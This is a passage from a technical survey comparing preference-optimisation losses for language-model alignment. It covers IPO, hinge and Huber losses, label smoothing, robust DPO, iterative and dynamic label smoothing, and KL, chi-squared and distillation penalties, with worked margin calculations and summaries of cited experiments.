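Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write DPO, IPO and several other methods as f(βΔ) with different functions f, and sort them by how they behave at large margins. The logistic and exponential losses keep pushing the margin up. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βΔ), and its square stop pushing once βΔ reaches 1. The squared loss, (βΔ − 1)², which is IPO with β = 2τ, pulls the margin back down when βΔ exceeds 1. Tang and colleagues repeated the three-response experiment with all of these losses, and only the logistic and exponential losses drove the winner's probability towards 1.

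The pull-back can keep other pairs below their target margin, as the total ordering of a, b and c shows. At the IPO optimum, a and b are 1/(3τ) apart, as are b and c, while a and c are 2/(3τ) apart, so no pair is at the target of 1/(2τ). The loss pulls a and c together even though the model ranks them correctly, and this holds the two neighbouring pairs at two-thirds of the target. With ten responses in a total ordering, neighbours reach only a fifth of the target.

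Defenders of IPO can reply that this is the intended result. The squared loss recovers differences in win rate, which cannot add up to more than 1 however many responses there are. Someone who wants only a correct ranking by some margin would choose a one-sided loss, such as the hinge. The hinge also has a finite minimiser, because it reaches zero at finite parameters on any separable dataset. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) applies a hinge to each response's implicit reward separately, so that training does not update a small model on responses that have already moved far enough.

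Tan's loss lies between the two. Its main term is −z·e^(−z) with z = βΔ, which has its minimum at z = 1. Beyond that target, the pull back toward it is strongest at z = 2 and then fades. Tan also argues, incorrectly, that this loss avoids the very large gradients that DPO produces as the probability of y_l approaches zero. The argument concerns the derivative with respect to the probability itself. For both losses, that derivative is a factor of 1/π(y_l|x) times a term that decays at the same exponential rate in βΔ. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the log-probability of y_l never exceeds β.

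### Pairs far below the target

The gradient of a squared loss grows without limit as a pair's margin moves away from the target. The logistic loss also has its largest gradients on badly misranked pairs, but those gradients are bounded. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) warns that mislabelled pairs are often among the badly misranked ones, so even the logistic loss can overfit them. It proposes the loss −log[(e^m + a)/(e^m + 1)], where m is the reward margin and a is a small positive constant. The gradient of this loss is close to zero for badly misranked pairs, which limits the influence of bad labels. But the loss still falls as m grows, so it doesn't set a finite target margin.

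Xu and colleagues start from the opposite end, keeping the target and limiting the push. Their variant, TPO-H, replaces the straight line of IPO with a clamped one,

push = Δ* − Δ, limited to the range from −c to c,

where Δ* is the target. The corresponding loss is the Huber loss, which statisticians use to reduce the influence of outliers. It is quadratic near the target and linear further away. A very wide quadratic zone recovers IPO up to a constant factor. In TPO-H, Δ is the difference between average log-probabilities per token, without a reference term.

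The table compares the push of these losses on a pair, with the target at m = 1 where there is one, c = 1 and a = 0.01. Negative numbers mean that the loss pulls the margin down:

| Loss | m = −5 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.007 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | 12 | 2 | 0 | −8 |
| Tan's main term | 890 | 1 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Clamped (TPO-H) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
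| Loss from *Unbiased Alignment* | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.007 |

Tan's loss has the mildest pull-back of the two-sided losses but by far the largest push on misranked pairs. Adam removes a loss's overall scale, but not these differences between pairs in the same batch.

The clamp has not produced a consistent gain. Xu and colleagues compared TPO-H with SimPO on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters using IFEval, an instruction-following test that needs no judge. The two methods scored within 0.1 points of each other on two models, and TPO-H scored 2.2 points higher on the third. After training on UltraFeedback, the share of pairs TPO-H ranked correctly was 1.2 to 9.0 percentage points lower than SimPO's on all three models. SimPO has no finite target, so these results do not suggest that a target is decisive.

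### The same target for every pair

IPO's derivation gives each pair its own ideal margin, (g(y) − g(y'))/τ, but the loss on each labelled pair has the same target, 1/(2τ). The model learns the individual margins only by averaging over labels, when the same responses appear in many comparisons or similar pairs receive different labels. In most language-model datasets each response appears once, so a model with enough capacity can fit every pair to 1/(2τ) without averaging.

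In the two-response case, if people prefer y₁ at a rate p, the ideal margin is (p − ½)/τ. (Xu and colleagues derive the same value for training with a fraction 1 − p of flipped labels.) With τ = 0.1 and one label per pair:

| Preference rate p | Ideal margin | Margin fitted to a majority label | Margin fitted to a minority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.1 | 5 | −5 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 5 | −5 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 5 | −5 |

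The error is finite, a clear improvement on DPO's infinite margins, but near-ties get the same margin as unanimous preferences, and a mislabelled pair gets the full target margin in the wrong direction. The squared loss is also less selective than the logistic loss. In a linear model, only the support pairs determine the max-margin direction that the logistic loss converges to, whereas every pair, including the mislabelled ones, affects the least-squares solution.

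For this reason, *AMaPO* (2025) objects to using the same target for every pair. It defines the right margin for a pair as the difference between the two responses' rewards under the optimal reward function, so the margin varies from pair to pair. Tan accepts this in principle, since the formula for the optimal policy implies it, but absorbs the unknown reward gap into β and gets the single target 1/β. Information about how strongly people prefer one response to the other has to come from repeated labels, graded ratings or generalisation across similar pairs, because a loss cannot supply it.

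### Does the shape of the loss matter in a finite run?

Tang and colleagues tested the losses on a summarisation task, with a separate 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. They tried a range of β values for each loss, trained for 20,000 steps and evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. With every loss, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The peaks were about equally high and came at similar KL divergences, but the best β was around 1 for the squared loss and its one-sided version and around 10 for most of the others.

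The losses behave similarly near the reference model, which partly explains this. For small m = βΔ, the logistic loss is approximately log 2 − m/2 + m²/8, a parabola with its minimum at m = 2, while the squared loss has its minimum at m = 1. Early in training, DPO therefore behaves like IPO with a weaker penalty, and a larger β can compensate. The losses differ qualitatively only at large margins, which a well-tuned or short run may never reach.

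Calandriello and colleagues trained a summarisation model with 770 million parameters on responses that it generated during training. IPO and DPO scored about the same at small τ, but IPO's score fell much faster as τ increased, as one would expect, since its target margin shrinks to 0.05 nats at τ = 10. A finite target thus keeps the strength setting τ effective however long training runs, but it also makes a poor choice of τ more harmful.

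The target also applies only to margins on the training pairs. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence matches that of a squared penalty on log-ratios when the responses come from the current policy, but IPO applies its penalty to responses from the dataset. In Tang and colleagues' summarisation runs, the squared penalty and the KL divergence rose together while the policy stayed near the reference model. The relationship weakened at small β, when the policy moved far from the reference model.

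## The case for softer labels

One vote for a response does not show that everyone would prefer it, yet the logistic loss treats each recorded label as certain. Advocates of softer labels therefore keep the same loss but replace the certain label with a probability. If a single vote counts as, say, 95% support for y_w, a finite reward gap minimizes the loss.

The usual technique is label smoothing, which treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε. Eric Mitchell applied it to DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. With m = βΔ, the loss on a pair is

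−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m) = −log σ(m) + εm.

Smoothing thus adds a penalty of ε per unit of reward margin to the ordinary DPO loss. The push on m is σ(−m) − ε, which is zero when σ(−m) = ε, or

Δ* = (1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε).

At β = 0.1 this gives:

| ε | Reward margin | Δ* in nats | Change in the odds of y_w over y_l |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 46.0 | 9 × 10^19 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 29.4 | 6 × 10^12 |
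| 0.1 | 2.20 | 22.0 | 3 × 10^9 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 13.9 | 1 × 10^6 |

These targets are finite but large. With ε = 0.05, β would have to be about 0.59 to bring Δ* down to 5 nats, which is IPO's target at τ = 0.1. Smoothing does make β limit drift again, since doubling β halves the target.

The smoothed loss has a finite minimiser for a linear model on any dataset, because it rises without bound when any margin goes to plus or minus infinity. Adding a fraction a of a win for each side gives the same loss, up to scale, with ε = a/(1 + 2a). However, training approaches the target slowly. In the one-pair equation with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the remaining distance eventually halves every 1,460 units of time, compared with every 35 under IPO at τ = 0.1.

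As with IPO, comparisons that share responses pull each other off target. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, with one vote each and ε = 0.1, so that every pair has a target gap of 2.20. By symmetry the best rewards are s, 0 and −s. Setting the total push on a to zero gives

σ(s) + σ(2s) = 1.8,

so s is about 1.63. Neighbours end up 1.63 apart and the outer pair 3.27 apart, and no pair is at its own target. For a policy with three possible responses and a uniform reference model, these rewards give a a probability of 0.81 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, a's probability is within one ten-millionth of 1.

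### Why flipped labels are different from soft ones

Xu and colleagues prove that when a random fraction ε of labels is wrong, the averaged equation for DPO has the same fixed point as with label smoothing, (1/β) log((1 − ε)/ε). This suggests that real labelling errors might bound the margin as smoothing does, and they conclude that noise acts as a regulariser.

Their proof averages the gradient on each pair over possible label flips, so the correct label pushes the margin up with weight 1 − ε and the wrong label pushes it down with weight ε. This describes a pair that appears in training with both labels, in those proportions. In a fixed dataset with one vote per pair, each pair has only one label, so the data are still separable for a model that can memorise the pairs. The model can drive the margin towards plus infinity on correctly labelled pairs and towards minus infinity on flipped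 ones.

Xu and colleagues say their approximation is exact in the limit of many samples. This is true if the number of pairs grows while the model's capacity stays fixed, because the model can then no longer fit individual flips.

A linear example shows how the two accounts fit together. The data are 1,000 pairs, 10% of them with flipped labels. All pairs share a feature that favours the truly better response by 1, and each pair also has a private feature of size 1 that occurs in no other pair. At the start, gradient descent raises the shared weight 800 times as fast as it changes any private weight. The shared weight soon comes close to log 9 = 2.20, the fixed point in the theorem, and seems to settle there. But the private weights continue to fit individual labels, including the wrong ones, which lets the shared weight grow again. Noise therefore delays the divergence and slows it by a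 fifth. In the max-margin solution the shared weight is 0.80, so the margin of a new pair eventually grows like 0.8 log t, compared with about log t for clean labels.

The distinction matters less for a squared loss. An IPO model's average margin in the direction of the true preference is (1 − 2ε)/(2τ), whether the model averages over the flipped labels or memorises them.

Even a loss that models the flips exactly has no finite target for m. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) write the probability of the recorded label under random flips as (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m). The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, which keeps falling as m grows. Up to a constant, this is the loss that *Unbiased Alignment* proposed to limit the influence of bad labels, with a = ε/(1 − ε). Conservative DPO's finite target comes from minimising an upper bound on this loss.

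### Noise and smoothing in measured runs

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DPO at β = 0.1 on 500 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to competition mathematics problems, with different fractions of flipped labels:

| Fraction flipped | Fixed point in nats | Fixed point × 4.4 | Measured final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 1,041 |
| 0.05 | 29.4 | 130 | 114 |
| 0.1 | 22.0 | 97 | 97 |
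| 0.2 | 13.9 | 61 | 64 |

The factor of 4.4 is the effective coupling that Xu and colleagues fitted to the run without noise. The formula matches the noisy runs well with this factor, but the factor is hard to justify because, as they point out, a coupling that only changes how fast a margin moves cannot change where the push is zero. At a margin of 114 nats, βΔ is 11.4, and the averaged push in the theorem is strongly downward. Their margins leave out the reference term, but a constant offset cannot explain the excess, because the differences between the noisy runs are also too large. They suggest that interactions between pairs can move the fixed point. Memorising individual labels would also move the margins past it.

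The size of the drop from 1,041 is also uncertain. DPO's margin on clean data after 1,000 steps ranged from 152 to 2,219 across four random seeds, and the lowest is only a third higher than the result with 5% noise.

The direction of the effect is better supported. Flipping 10% of the labels reduced the final margin from 465 to 44 on a larger set of 11,600 mathematics examples, from 257 to 41 on grade-school problems and from 160 to 46 on programming tasks. All three noisy runs ended at about twice the formula's 22 nats. The run on the larger mathematics set made about one pass through the data (3,000 steps of four pairs each), so the model had little opportunity to memorise flipped labels. That run is evidence about the early plateau in the linear example, not about the eventual limit. The programming run made about eleven passes and ended at a similar multiple of the formula's value, so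 the number of passes alone does not explain the excess.

For smoothing, Xu and colleagues used SimPO instead of DPO. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 60,000 pairs for 5,000 steps, with one seed:

| ε | Formula | Final margin | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 | 1,605 | 52% |
| 0.03 | 35 | 1,264 | 52% |
| 0.05 | 29 | 832 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 22 | 455 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 14 | 341 | 51% |

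More smoothing gave smaller margins, as the formula predicts, but they were 21 to 36 times the predicted size. Xu and colleagues, who give the range as 25 to 35, again attribute the excess to the effective coupling.

A difference in units may explain much of the discrepancy. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, so the formula gives a gap in nats per token. An average gap of 832 nats per token is implausible, which suggests that the measured margins are for whole responses. If each response had 200 tokens, 832 nats would be about 4 nats per token, far below the target of 29. Training would then have ended long before the target had much effect, and the margins would be smaller at larger ε because the gradients were weaker during training.

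The sweep also does not show that smoothing stopped the growth. Xu and colleagues report that SimPO without smoothing passed 500 nats and kept growing, but three of the five smoothed runs also ended above 500. In their benchmark comparisons, smoothing raised SimPO's scores slightly and lowered DPO's.

### Subtracting the noise instead

Chowdhury and colleagues object that conservative DPO is biased. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the average of its loss over the flips differs from the DPO loss on clean labels. Their alternative, robust DPO, subtracts the loss for the opposite label:

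[−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)]/(1 − 2ε) = −log σ(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε).

The robust DPO loss, averaged over random label flips, equals the loss on clean labels. Its gradient pushes the margin m upward with strength σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), so robust DPO adds a constant reward for margin, whereas conservative DPO adds a constant penalty.

On separable data this makes the divergence worse. As a margin grows, σ(−m) vanishes but the constant remains, so the push tends to ε/(1 − 2ε) and the margin grows linearly. The loss itself goes to minus infinity. For a single pair with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the one-pair equation gives these values of Δ:

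| Time | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 19.0 | 25.1 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 29.3 | 83.9 |
| 100,000 | 69.0 | 29.4 | 584 |

Robust DPO's correction works as intended when a pair has many votes. If a fraction f of them go to the less popular response, robust DPO fits that response's rate as (f − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is the true rate when ε is the true error rate. With f = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the fitted rate is 0.056. With a single vote, f is 0, so the corrected rate is negative and no finite margin can match it.

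Chowdhury and colleagues assume bounded parameters, so their guarantees do not conflict with this calculation. Under that assumption, and if the data cover the features well, noise multiplies the number of pairs needed for a given error by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 at ε = 0.1 and 25 at ε = 0.4.

Robust DPO also did well in their experiments. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the average reward from a sentiment classifier was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. Ordinary DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99.

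Several features of this task favour robust DPO. Positive sentiment is a simple feature common to all pairs, each film opening had four reviews that supplied up to six comparisons, and training lasted only 1.6 passes over the data. The model therefore probably averaged over the flipped labels instead of memorising them. With averaging, the flips already reduce the best average reward margin to log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Smoothing with ε = 0.4 applies the same noise again and reduces the margin to log(0.52/0.48) = 0.08, which leaves little preference to learn.

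Smoothing helped when Chowdhury and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the same task. The final policy's average reward was 0.78 with the standard loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the robust loss, although the rewards for individual reviews varied widely.

The experiment on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness used ε = 0.1, though the true error rate is unknown. With Llama-2-7B, the improvement in win rate over the starting model was 51.2% for robust DPO, 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. These results favour the robust loss in short runs, while the one-pair calculation concerns long runs.

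### Iterative data smoothing

Conservative DPO softens every label equally. Zhu and colleagues instead let the reward model soften labels during training. Their method, iterative data smoothing, starts with every recorded winner at y = 1 and alternates between two updates:

1. Update the reward model by gradient descent on the logistic loss with the current labels.
2. Replace each label y with (1 − γ)y + γp, where p is the model's current probability for the recorded winner and γ is a step size between 0 and 1.

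The method relies on the reward gap between two responses changing faster when they have been compared more often. With many comparisons, the gap matches the observed preference rate before the labels have changed much. With only one, the label softens before the gap has grown far.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the reward gap for a frequently compared pair comes close to the value implied by the observed rate if training is long enough for the gap to adjust but too short for the labels to move much. In their analysis, the two updates have a single resting point, where the gap is zero and the label is ½, so very long training would erase the preference.

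This last result requires divided votes. When all votes on a pair agree, as they must when there is only one, the updates balance wherever the label equals the predicted probability. For infinitesimal steps, let the gap d change at the rate a(y − σ(d)) and the label at the rate γ(σ(d) − y). Then d/a + y/γ stays constant. Starting from d = 0 and y = 1, training ends where

d(1 + e^d) = a/γ.

| Speed ratio a/γ | Final gap | Final label |
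|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 3.36 | 0.97 |

For isolated pairs with one vote each, iterative data smoothing is thus close to ordinary label smoothing, with an ε that depends on the two step sizes. The gap stays finite, but it does not reflect how many people would agree with the vote.

Shared parameters let the method use similar pairs to correct labelling errors, but it can also reinforce the model's own mistakes about unusual pairs. Zhu and colleagues used γ = 0.7 for language models. If the reward model gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.9 after the first epoch, the new label is 0.93. If it gives the winner only 0.2, because similar pairs were labelled the other way, the new label is 0.44, so the next epoch's target slightly favours the other response.

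In their experiments, iterative data smoothing prevented the rise in test loss. It also helped the policy, whose reward, as measured by the model that had supplied the labels, kept rising instead of declining as it had with standard training. Larger reward models improved more after the first epoch, perhaps because they estimated the new labels more accurately.

Some of the gain in test loss may come from checkpoint selection, since Zhu and colleagues found that restoring the best checkpoint after every epoch helped. This is less of a concern for the policy comparison, because both policies used the reward model with the lowest validation loss.

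### Dynamic labels

Label smoothing treats all single votes alike, even when the starting model already has a sound preference. Suppose two responses have a true reward gap of 1, and the starting model strongly favours the better one. A single vote goes against the better response with probability 0.27, and when it does, ordinary training pushes the policy away from that response. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) proposes dynamic labels to prevent this.

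Let q be the share of votes for the more popular response and d the policy's log-probability gap between the two responses, without a reference term. At each step, they compute the label that would make the gradient zero,

(σ(d) − (1 − q))/(2q − 1),

and move the current label part of the way towards it. When the vote is unanimous, this expression is simply σ(d), so the rule coincides with iterative data smoothing. When votes are divided, dynamic labels do not share the resting point at a tie.

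Rashidinejad and Tian prove that, with suitable step sizes, the learned preference stays almost the same as the starting model's for rarely compared pairs and converges to the observed rate for frequently compared ones. The bound on the convergence speed becomes uninformative as q approaches 1, so the theorem gives little guidance about how a policy learns unanimous preferences.

They tested the labels with their own loss, POWER, which compares length-normalised log-probabilities and adds a term that raises the probability of preferred responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B. The base runs used existing responses, and the instruct runs used responses sampled from the starting model:

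| Prompts and starting model | DPO | Conservative DPO | POWER | POWER with dynamic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base | 18.5% | 19.1% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| HelpSteer2, instruct | 40.9% | 42.3% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback, base | 22.5% | 21.1% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| UltraFeedback, instruct | 44.2% | 45.0% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

Dynamic labels added 2.0 to 3.6 percentage points in every setting. On Arena-Hard, another test with a language model as judge, they added 1.3 to 3.5 points. Uniform smoothing raised DPO's Arena-Hard score in both instruct settings, by 4.8 and 1.1 points, and lowered it in both base settings, by 1.5 and 1.9. The comparison supports labels that adapt to each pair, but only in combination with POWER's other changes to the loss.

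### Choosing ε

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that values of ε from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most annotation noise. Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 on human preferences and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out pairs. Accuracy can show which ε produces the best rankings, but it gives little information about the scale of the rewards. The ordinary logistic loss on held-out labels is a better guide to that scale.

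For a model that memorises its training pairs, the right ε is the rate at which two independent labellers disagree. If a fraction p of people prefer one response, two labellers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.8 this is 32%, more than the 20% who prefer the other response, because the recorded vote may come from the minority. A developer can estimate the average disagreement rate by having other people relabel a sample of the pairs. For a model that generalises across pairs, this rate is too high a value for ε, since conflicting votes on similar pairs already soften the model's predictions.

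No single ε suits every pair, just as no single IPO target does. With ε = 0.1, every isolated pair gets a reward gap of 2.20. The correct gap is 0.04 if people prefer the chosen response 51% of the time and 4.60 if they prefer it 99% of the time. Uniform smoothing therefore makes the gap too large for near-ties and too small for near-unanimous judgments, such as the rejection of a plainly dangerous answer.

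Repeated votes or annotators' confidence ratings would allow a separate ε for each pair. Without them, the training method has to estimate which labels are doubtful. *RE-PO* does this with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the probability that each label is correct and training with weights based on those estimates. If the weights only scale the loss on the recorded labels and stay positive, the margins still have no finite limit on separable data. A model that has memorised a wrong label may also assign that label a high probability of being correct, so the estimates are most useful before the model memorises the labels.

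## The case for an explicit penalty on drift

β does not hold a DPO policy near its reference model, because the loss contains no working constraint. The direct remedy is to leave the logistic term alone and add a penalty:

L = −log σ(βΔ) + λ·(measure of drift).

Candidate penalties include KL divergence in either direction, the χ² divergence and the squared norm of the parameters. They differ in whether the penalised loss has a finite minimiser, and this difference appears even in the smallest example.

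### Reverse and forward KL with two responses

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The policy then produces y_w with probability σ(Δ), and DPO pushes Δ up with strength βσ(−βΔ), which is close to βe^(−βΔ) when βΔ is large.

Differentiating the reverse KL divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), with respect to Δ gives its pull back towards zero:

λΔ·σ(Δ)·σ(−Δ).

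This pull peaks near Δ = 1.5 and then fades like λΔe^(−Δ). When β is below 1, as it is in almost all DPO training, the pull fades faster than DPO's push, so the push is stronger at large enough margins whatever λ is.

The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), pulls with strength (λ/2)·tanh(Δ/2), which rises towards λ/2 and stays there. The total loss is convex in Δ and goes to infinity on both sides, so it has exactly one minimum. At β = 0.1 the two penalties give:

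| λ | Reverse KL: local minimum | Reverse KL: margin runs away beyond | Forward KL: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | 0 | 29.4 |
| 0.1 | none | 0 | 2.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 3.8 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 4.8 | 0.20 |

With λ = 1, an isolated pair that starts at Δ = 0 settles at Δ = 0.20 under either penalty. But if updates from other pairs push Δ past 4.8, reverse KL no longer brings it back. With λ below about 0.2, the pair never settles under reverse KL.

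A local minimum may also not be the global minimum. Reverse KL cannot exceed log 2 here, so the total loss approaches 0.693λ as the margin goes to infinity. For λ = 0.5, that limit is 0.35, well below the loss of 0.68 at the local minimum. For λ = 1, the loss at the local minimum is lower than the limit by 0.005.

Reverse KL works in RLHF because the gradient of the reward term shrinks in the same way. The expected reward is an average over the policy's own responses, so its gradient with respect to Δ also contains the factor σ(Δ)σ(−Δ). The two gradients shrink together, and they still balance at Δ = gap/β. DPO's gradient comes from a fixed dataset and lacks that factor.

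At large margins, forward KL grows like Δ/2, so the penalty is equivalent to label smoothing with ε = λ/(2β). The first row of the table has the same target, 29.4 nats, as smoothing with ε = 0.05.

### Why long responses loosen the bound

The forward KL penalty weights each response by its probability under the reference model. If every response has its own free score, the pull on the score of y_l is λ(π_ref(y_l) − π(y_l)), which never exceeds λπ_ref(y_l). The margin therefore has to grow until DPO's push has become that small. When π_ref(y_l) is well below β/λ, this happens at about

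Δ = (1/β)·log(β/(λπ_ref(y_l)) − 1).

For two responses, β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the minimum moves as follows:

| π_ref(y_l) | Δ at the minimum |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 22 |
| 10^(−6) | 115 |
| e^(−300) | 2,977 |

A response of a few hundred tokens can easily have a probability of e^(−300). The minimum is still finite, but no training run would come near it.

In practice the penalty is weaker still, because developers can't sum over all responses and instead estimate forward KL from a sample of the reference model's outputs. A response with probability e^(−300) will not be in the sample, so the estimated penalty contains no term for y_l. If each response's score can vary independently, the loss then has no finite minimiser. Any limit on the margin has to come from parameters that y_l shares with the sampled responses.

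Even so, both penalties limit what they measure. At the start of training, the KL divergence is zero and the DPO loss is log 2. If the penalty is computed exactly, any policy with a lower total loss must have a KL divergence below 0.693/λ, averaged over the prompts. Reverse KL therefore limits drift in the text the policy generates, even while the margins on the training pairs diverge.

### Reward distillation

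Fisch and colleagues, who proved that DPO's margins are infinite when no response appears in more than one pair, propose two remedies. One trains a separate reward model r and then fits the policy's implicit reward gaps to it with a squared loss,

[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βΔ]².

Distillation gives each pair its own finite target, Δ = (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β, which avoids the objection that IPO gives every pair the same target. IPO is the special case in which the reward is 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The distillation loss needs no preference labels, so it can use any number of unlabelled pairs. If the pairs cover all prompts and responses, the policy that minimises the loss is the optimal RLHF policy for r, whether or not people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

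The reward model that supplies the targets is normally trained on the same separable data, so distillation passes any errors in the size or sign of its reward gaps on to the policy.

### Pessimism over several reward models

The other remedy starts from doubt about which reward model is right. Given a set of plausible reward models r_i, the policy should do well even under the least favourable one:

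max over π, min over i, of E_π[r_i] − E_ref[r_i] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Here E_ref is the average over the reference model's responses, so the first two terms are the policy's gain over the reference model. Fisch and colleagues turn this into a forward KL penalty by exchanging the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward r, the best policy π_r satisfies r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this into the gain gives

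β·KL(π_r‖π_ref) + β·KL(π_ref‖π_r).

Subtracting the reverse KL term of the objective leaves β·KL(π_ref‖π_r). The pessimistic choice is then the policy π_r with the smallest forward KL divergence from the reference model.

The exchange is not valid for every set of reward models. Suppose the set contains two, one preferring A to B by 1 and the other B to A by 1, with β = 1 and a uniform reference model. Any move away from the reference model lowers the score under one of them, so the pessimistic policy is the reference model, with a score of 0. The theorem instead selects a policy that produces one of the responses 73% of the time and has a worst-case score of −0.34. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, trace the problem to convexity. The exchange works if the set also contains every average of its members, but this is not guaranteed when neural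 networks represent the rewards.

The forward KL penalty can still be useful without this justification. Fisch and colleagues add it to the distillation loss, and also directly to the DPO loss, a combination they call pessimistic DPO. Increasing an already large reward gap to infinity hardly lowers the DPO loss, so even a small penalty should favour a finite gap.

They prove this for one pair, estimating forward KL on the two training responses themselves. With the probability of y_w held fixed and the penalty's weight set to β/α, the best margin is

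Δ = (1/β)·log(α − 1), for α > 1.

This is the target of label smoothing with ε = 1/α. It does not loosen for long responses, because the estimate counts y_l as one full observation no matter how improbable it is. In their experiments, Fisch and colleagues instead estimated the penalty using fresh samples from the reference model, which had given slightly better results in early trials. The proof does not cover that version, though the penalty did reduce the measured growth in KL divergence from the reference model.

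They also compared pessimistic DPO with IPO in a simulation with three ranked responses. Adding the comparison between the best and the worst response compressed IPO's probabilities noticeably but hardly changed pessimistic DPO's.

### Summaries with a length bias

The main experiment tested the effect of preference data that is misleading about length. Fisch and colleagues trained an "oracle" reward model on human judgments of TL;DR summaries of Reddit posts and used it to relabel all the pairs. Among pairs in which one summary was at least 10% longer than the other, the relabelled data preferred the longer one 61% of the time. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary was preferred a fraction ρ of the time, for ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1.

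All models started from PaLM 2 XS, a small Google language model. For each ρ, the researchers compared DPO and IPO with distillation from one reward model, pessimistic DPO, the combination of the two, and pessimistic distillation from five reward models. They trained those five on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. The oracle scored the resulting policies, with these results:

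- **ρ of 0.5 or less.** Every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO (p < 0.01). The five-model version generally did best.
- **ρ above 0.6.** Distillation from a single reward model did best, again significantly better than DPO and IPO.
- **Pessimistic DPO.** The penalty without distillation gave no benefit relative to the distillation methods at any ρ.

The last result is the most relevant to the case for a penalty, because pessimistic DPO is the only variant that adds a penalty to DPO and changes nothing else. The penalty's weight in these runs rose from 10^(−4) to 10^(−2). At β = 0.1, even in the uniform two-response case, the minimum would be at 76 nats with a weight of 10^(−4) and at 29 nats with a weight of 10^(−2), so the penalty may have been too weak to matter.

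Besides finite margins, the choice of reward models could also explain the success of the five-model version. The researchers knew which bias they had introduced and built the ensemble from models that differed in that bias. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy mostly matched the reward models trained on data that favoured long ones, which were closer to the oracle. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain.

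On the Anthropic Helpfulness data, which had no added bias, the differences were small. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the win rate against the starting model was 65.8% for the five-model version, 65.6% for single-model distillation and 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons with DPO, the five-model version won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while single-model distillation won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

### The χ² divergence

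Huang and colleagues argue that KL divergence is too weak a penalty even when all rewards are bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under a reverse KL penalty can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about e^(R/β). Under a χ² penalty, which averages the squared relative change in probability,

½·E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²],

the factor is at most about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are roughly 22,000 and 11.

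In an example adapted from their paper, the reference model produces response A half the time, B and C once in 2,000 times each, and D otherwise. The true rewards are ½ for A, 1 for B and 0 for C and D. The learner considers only two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps B and C. There is at least a 6% chance that neither B nor C appears in 1,000 comparisons, in which case both functions fit the data equally well. If the learner picks the wrong one, the DPO policy at β = 0.05 produces the worthless response C 96% of the time. Adding a forward KL penalty does not help, since it has the same value for both functions. A policy with the same wrong reward function and a combined χ² and KL penalty produces C only 0.5% of the time.

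Rashidinejad and Tian object that this kind of example requires training to change the parameters for responses that never occur in the data, which gradient descent would not do if each response had its own parameter. The objection is weaker for a language model, because its responses share parameters.

To optimise the combined penalty without a reward model, Huang and colleagues repeat the DPO derivation. The result, χPO, replaces the logarithm in the implicit reward with z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The reward margin becomes

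m = βΔ + β(z_w − z_l).

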